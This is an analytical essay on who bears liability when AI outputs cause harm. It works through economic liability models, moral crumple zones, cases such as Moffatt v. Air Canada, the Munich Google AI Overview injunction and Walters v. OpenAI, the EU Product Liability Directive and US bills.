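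Withdrawing an answer can also increase harm. If the customer turns to an online forum whose advice causes $5 of harm on average, she and the people around her are $3 worse off per question. Buiten and colleagues expect AI to be generally safer than the alternatives, and they warn that strict liability could discourage its use. They suggest that this risk strengthens the case for public support of innovation. A subsidy for each useful answer would keep the retailer's chatbot running. Unlike an exemption from liability, it would also leave the retailer with a reason to check the answers. But the government would have to know which answers are useful. Liability can also increase use, since people may be more willing to adopt a system whose maker has to pay for its mistakes.

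### Care by both sides

*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* argues that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so their makers and users still need incentives to take care. One way to provide them is strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which the retailer pays for the harm unless the customer took less care than the law requires.

In the earlier warranty example, the retailer and the customer could each prevent half the errors for $3 an answer. Under a full warranty, only the retailer took care, and the total cost was $8. Suppose instead that the retailer must pay only if the customer mentioned the water temperature. The customer will then take $3 worth of care to keep her right to compensation, and the retailer will spend $3 to avoid paying it, so the total cost falls to $6.

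Ordinary negligence can produce the same result, because a customer who expects the retailer to meet its standard also expects to bear any loss herself. Comparative negligence, under which two careless parties share the loss, can also produce it. All these rules depend on the court setting the right standards. A court can check the chat log to see whether a customer mentioned the temperature, but there may be no record of whether she read the data sheet. If the law required every user to verify every answer, the retailer in the shared-answer example could avoid paying customers who hadn't checked. Customers would then have to do $5,000 worth of checking that the retailer could do for $300.

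Shavell proves that even with the right standards, no liability rule based only on care and harm can also make both sides choose the right level of activity. The retailer will give too many answers unless it bears the full loss from errors, and customers will act on too many unless they bear it too. Both would bear the full loss if the retailer paid damages to the state instead of to customers, but few people would accept a system that never compensates victims. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) considers a milder approach, in which the parties share the loss that remains after both have taken care.

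A developer's care may also prevent accidents only if the deployer is careful too, and vice versa. Suppose a medical chatbot is safe only if the developer's model reads dosage tables correctly and the hospital keeps the tables up to date. In a numerical example from Buiten and colleagues, the chance of a €1 million accident is 3% if both parties take care and 5% if either fails to. Care by both therefore reduces the expected loss by €20,000. If they split any damages equally, each saves only €10,000 by being careful. A developer whose care costs €12,000 will skip it, even if the hospital's care costs only €4,000 and the combined €16,000 is less than the €20,000 saved.

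A court that can't tell who was careless could instead charge the hospital and the developer €400,000 each if an accident happens when the risk was 5%, and nothing if the risk was 3%. Carelessness would then cost either party an expected €20,000, which is enough to deter it. But a careful hospital might have to pay for the developer's failure, and the court would again need to know both probabilities.

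### When few victims recover

The incentives in these examples are weaker if victims don't claim. The homeowner will make her $5 check if she has to pay the full $800 that a wrong answer costs other people, on top of her own $200. If only one victim in ten recovers, her expected liability for a wrong answer is $80, and checking saves her

0.02 × 0.8 × ($200 + $80) = $4.48

That is less than $5, so she still skips the check. The law is on the victims' side, but it changes nothing.

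Victims may not sue, either because they never learn that an AI answer was involved or because suing would cost more than they lost. Shavell gives the example of a $100 loss that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance to 1%. If suing costs $200, nobody sues, so the injurer takes no care and the loss happens every time. If victims could be relied on to sue, the average total cost of care, losses and lawsuits would fall from $100 to $4. A government could subsidise such claims, but it would have to distinguish them from lawsuits that cost a lot and prevent little harm. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

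Proving the cause can be another obstacle. Suppose wrong chatbot answers cause 40% of leaks like the neighbour's and worn pipes cause the rest, but nobody can tell which leak is which. A court that requires a probability above 50% will never make the retailer pay. It could instead make the retailer pay 40% of each loss, or $320 of every $800. Over 100 leaks that comes to $32,000, which equals the harm the retailer caused if the court has the right percentage.

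Courts can also raise damages to make up for the victims who don't recover. If one victim in ten recovers, multiplying damages by ten gives an $8,000 award and restores the expected liability to $800. An award slightly above $1,125 would make the $5 check worthwhile for the producer, but not a $10 check that caught the same errors, even though that check would also benefit society. Shavell recommends such multiples only where injurers often escape liability, because elsewhere they lead to too much caution. Large awards may also attract more claims, which would make a multiple of ten too high, and a poor producer can't pay them.

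### Moral crumple zones

Liability does little good when it falls on someone who can't prevent the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

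One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early press reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing about trouble with a clogged filter. In 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, attention soon turned to the safety driver. But the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car.

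Operators don't always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and her cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. But she suggests that public perceptions of blame may influence official reports and discourage people who believe they are at fault from using their legal rights.

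In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), the psychologist David Woods described a related problem, in which a computer offers a solution to a person who remains responsible for the outcome. The person can overrule it in principle, but in practice he can only accept or reject what it offers, and the consequences of a mistaken rejection may be too serious. He may end up accepting everything or finding reasons to reject everything. Woods would rather have the machine supply evidence that helps the person reach a decision, which would also make checking cheaper.

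Suppose an insurer gives a reviewer 30 seconds to check each AI-written letter, although comparing a letter with the claim file takes three minutes. Threatening to punish him for missed errors won't give him the time he needs. The insurer can prevent the errors more cheaply by reducing his workload, or by having the software show the relevant page of the file beside each letter. If the law holds the insurer liable for its employees' mistakes, the insurer has a reason to make these changes, but it may still prefer to dismiss the reviewer after an error and give his replacement the same 30 seconds.

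Some people who answer for AI work do have the means to check it. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that companies can buy AI work from outside suppliers and still be responsible for it. An audit firm might buy software that extracts figures from invoices and replace the supplier at will. But if the audit is expensive to verify and the firm must stand behind it, the firm will keep the evidence, the review and the final signature in-house. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate this theory with examples but do not test it on data.

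Karen Feigh, in the essay republished by the Kansas Press Association, says that workers who remain accountable for AI-assisted output need the time, training and authority to verify it. An auditor can ask for missing documents, charge for the extra hours and refuse to sign, so making her liable can lead to more checking. The insurer's reviewer can do none of those things, so making him liable mainly determines who loses a job when a letter is wrong.

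## What courts and legislators have decided

When someone sues over a false AI output, the producer often argues that it warned the user, who could have checked. This defence is strongest when the user is the one suing, since she may have read the warning and skipped an easy check. A third party never saw the warning and had nothing to check. Yet three of the four best-known cases concern false statements about a third party, and courts disagree about whether a warning to the user should weaken the third party's claim.

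### A link that contradicted the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a user sued the airline over its chatbot's advice. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death in November 2022, and the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot also gave him a link to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which contradicted this advice. Air Canada later refused the refund.

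According to Business Law Today, Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

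Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer in a minute or two by opening the link. But the tribunal considered what a customer may assume, and a customer has no obvious reason to trust an airline's web page more than its chatbot. The decision is final, but it comes from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

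### False accusations in an AI Overview

Verlagshaus24 is a Munich publishing house's online shop. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the shop's name. Searching for both produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overview listed supposed signs of the scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and didn't mention the publisher.

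The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They sent the complaint again through the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar text.

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations an AI Overview had made against a publisher and a subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an intermediary, which has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation of the law. The court decided that AI Overviews don't have this protection, because they are Google's own statements. The overview put the search results into its own words, arranged them under its own headings and answered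 the question with a yes. Above all, it connected the publisher with dubious companies, which none of the linked pages did. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026), an auditor who teaches private law in Milan, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

The court also considered who could check for errors. Google can compare its own overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, whereas a search engine can't readily find out whether a stranger's web page is true. Google hadn't made this comparison even after the publisher complained. If Google weren't responsible for the accusations, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

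### Why the links did not help Google

At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the overview by following its links, and that they knew they had to because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is generally still liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by doing more research. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, since many people read only the headline. The overview also made sense by itself and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable, so readers usually had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

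Browsing data support the court here. If 1,000 people saw the accusations and clicked as rarely as the people in Pew's study, about ten would have opened a source. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that even those who try to check an invented claim will struggle because it has no source. Someone who opened the law firm's article and found no mention of the publisher might have assumed the evidence was on another page.

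The court remarked that the overview gave no hint of unreliability, so the result might be different if Google displayed a prominent warning. The court also considered whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, but it didn't have to decide because the publisher had complained. Under such a rule, businesses would have to monitor what Google's AI writes about them, in summaries that can change from one search to the next, and perhaps pay a lawyer when they find a mistake.

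The burden of proof also affects who has to check. The court required Google to prove that factual claims were true if they seriously damaged a reputation. Google submitted customers' complaints from review sites and forums, but the court found these insufficient, and Google couldn't show that it or its AI had examined them. The publisher had to disprove a milder claim, that it worked with a certain debt collector, and lost on that point because it didn't.

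The publisher also lost on its objection to the claim that it sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because the court found no such statement in either of the overviews before it. But the official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the first overview, and its last sentence warns of a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way.

The ruling is an interim injunction, not a final judgment, and it awards no damages. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force.

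Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) decided another interim case in Google's favour. A perfume company complained that Google's AI texts used its trademarks to promote cheap imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the texts largely reflected the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court therefore didn't regard the texts as Google's own advertising.

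This was a trademark case, so it doesn't contradict the Munich ruling. The two decisions give producers a reason to keep outputs close to their sources, which also makes the outputs easier to check. But this may not protect a producer when the source is false. The Munich court held Google responsible even for accusations that might have come from customer reviews, because Google's AI had put them into new words.

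### What the disclaimers did for OpenAI

A year earlier, a court in Georgia had accepted much of the argument that failed in Munich. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial.

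Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, finds three reasons in the court's order why the defamation claim failed. OpenAI's disclaimers contributed to two of them.

First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong, and he knew from experience that it could produce "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open his link, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), and AEI notes that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit was filed. The judge wrote that the lack of defamatory meaning was enough to decide the case, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

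The court also found that OpenAI hadn't been at fault, partly because of its "robust and recurrent warnings" and partly because of its efforts to reduce hallucinations. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he hadn't rebutted OpenAI's expert. He argued that it was negligent to release a system that OpenAI knew would make mistakes, but the court replied that this would amount to strict liability. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges its care.

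Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, a point unrelated to the disclaimers. The order therefore doesn't show that the disclaimers would have been enough by themselves. If Riehl had been new to ChatGPT, and its output had included a claim to have read the document, the same warnings might not have persuaded the court.

Walters had warned the court against giving disclaimers so much weight. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says he doesn't know whether a story is true and then repeats it. Goldman says that lawsuits of this kind have no future if these disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim.

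The ruling makes sense for Riehl, who didn't believe the output and so can't have thought less of Walters because of it. It would make less sense if a thousand ordinary users saw the accusation, and 50 checked it while 950 believed it. A court that asks what a reasonable reader would do after so many warnings might decide that the 950 should not have believed it. Experiments have found that general warnings do little to change how people use AI answers, so a disclaimer can protect the producer in court without protecting the person falsely accused.

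The two courts differed partly because the claimants wanted different things. Walters sued for damages, so he had to show fault. The publisher wanted an order making Google stop, which it could get under German law without showing that Google had been careless or that the publisher had lost money. The courts also considered different readers. The Georgia court considered a journalist who had experience of ChatGPT's mistakes, while the Munich court considered an average search engine user.

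Blanchard and colleagues conclude from *Moffatt*, and from the sanctions on lawyers who filed invented citations, that disclosing the risk of error gives an organisation only limited protection. *Walters* suggests that disclosure can give more protection, but the facts were unusually favourable, and the decision is a trial court's final ruling that other courts need not follow. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* predicts harder cases in which users don't know about hallucinations, falsehoods reach millions of people, or companies ignore repeated complaints. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, doubts whether disclaimers will remain effective as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more.

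### Claims that courts have yet to decide

A harder case is under way in Delaware, where Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over statements by its former chatbot, Bard, and other AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the alleged falsehoods include accusations of sexual assault and a link to a well-known white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit.

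At this procedural stage, a judge asks only whether the claimant would have a case if his allegations were true. Adams wrote that the suit might eventually raise new questions about AI, but that ordinary defamation precedents were enough for now. The effect of any disclaimers is therefore still undecided.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot's responses. Before either side had gathered evidence, the judge declined to rule out that an AI tool might be able to examine its own programming. If this claim proceeds, Starbuck will need better evidence than those responses, because he also alleges that the chatbot produced made-up claims about him.

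Users have also begun to sue over bad advice. In July 2026 a Californian business owner sued OpenAI after relying on ChatGPT for legal guidance, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). Disclaimers could matter more there than in a defamation case, because the person who suffered the loss also received the warning.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

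European legislators have dealt with warnings more directly, but only for some kinds of loss. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business. A developer can also be liable when another company builds its model into a defective product.

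Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Money lost as a result of one of these harms counts too, such as wages lost after an injury. A purely financial loss does not, and neither does damage to a reputation. The Directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt, Walters or the Munich publisher, as these examples show:

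| Loss | Does the Directive cover this kind of loss? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after wrong advice about a dose | Yes |
| The neighbour's damaged ceiling | Yes, unless he uses the flat only for work |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes | Yes |
| A company's customer records that an AI agent deletes | No |
| A fare refund that a chatbot wrongly promised | No |
| A false accusation of running a scam | No |

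A warning does little to protect producers from liability for losses the Directive covers. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. Producers also can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms wouldn't reduce an injured person's claim. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not because somebody else was. The homeowner's failure to open the data sheet could therefore reduce her own claim against the chatbot's manufacturer, but not her neighbour's.

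The neighbour would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the leak. A court can presume either if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But a wrong answer may not count as a defect, because the preamble also states that information is not a product.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. A claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced it. Courts haven't yet had a chance to choose between these arguments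 under the new rules.

### Other statutes and bills

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so that October. Claims for lost money or reputation therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law, as in Munich.

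The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI outputs. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, but courts haven't settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a similar rule for its consumer protection laws in 2024. Such a rule would bar Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But AB 316 creates no new liability, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as a user who ignored a warning, was partly to blame.

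A New York bill, A222, would make businesses liable when their chatbots' wrong answers cause users financial or other losses. Businesses could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot.

Two federal bills from 2025 would divide the cost of AI errors in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work and where they fail. The professionals would then have to check the outputs. Neither bill has become law.

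### Whether liability makes AI withhold names

Critics of the Munich ruling expect companies to respond by providing less information. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that search tools will become cautious and stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others. Techdirt suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany. Chatbot companies can't do this because generated answers are their whole product, so some might leave any country that adopts the court's view.

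Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered nothing to support this. The ruling also costs Google less than the critics' predictions imply, because it awards no damages and the fines apply only if Google repeats the accusations. It still gives Google a reason to ensure these particular accusations never reappear, and the easiest way may be to block the publisher's name.

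In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a harassment scandal. The block also affected everyone who shared their names. Fear of lawsuits may not explain every blocked name, since OpenAI attributed at least one to a mistake.

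The Munich case itself is a counterexample. Google's overviews still named the publisher after it complained and before the court ruled. Later versions told readers not to confuse it with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts. This was better for both the publisher and readers than leaving the publisher out.

These are isolated cases, and they don't show that search engines have named fewer small businesses since May 2026. Researchers could test the prediction by repeating the same searches for a large sample of German businesses and comparing the results with those from a country without such a ruling. If Manic is right, businesses whose names resemble others' should disappear from the results first.

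A company that fears liability may have more reason to withhold accusations than to withhold names. Suppose a search company earns 2 cents from each overview about a small business, and one overview in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood that costs the company €5,000. That liability averages 5 cents per overview, so the company would rather show none. Checking every overview automatically would cost 1.7 cents each and catch 80% of the falsehoods, reducing the average liability to 1 cent. The total cost would then be 2.7 cents per overview, still more than the company earns.

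But nearly all the danger comes from overviews that accuse someone of wrongdoing. If these are one in 50, checking only them would cost about 0.03 cents per overview, and the company would keep almost 1 cent. If it withheld them all without checking, it would keep about 1.96 cents. It would then still name small businesses but no longer repeat accusations against them, even true ones, so users would not see warnings about companies that do run subscription traps.
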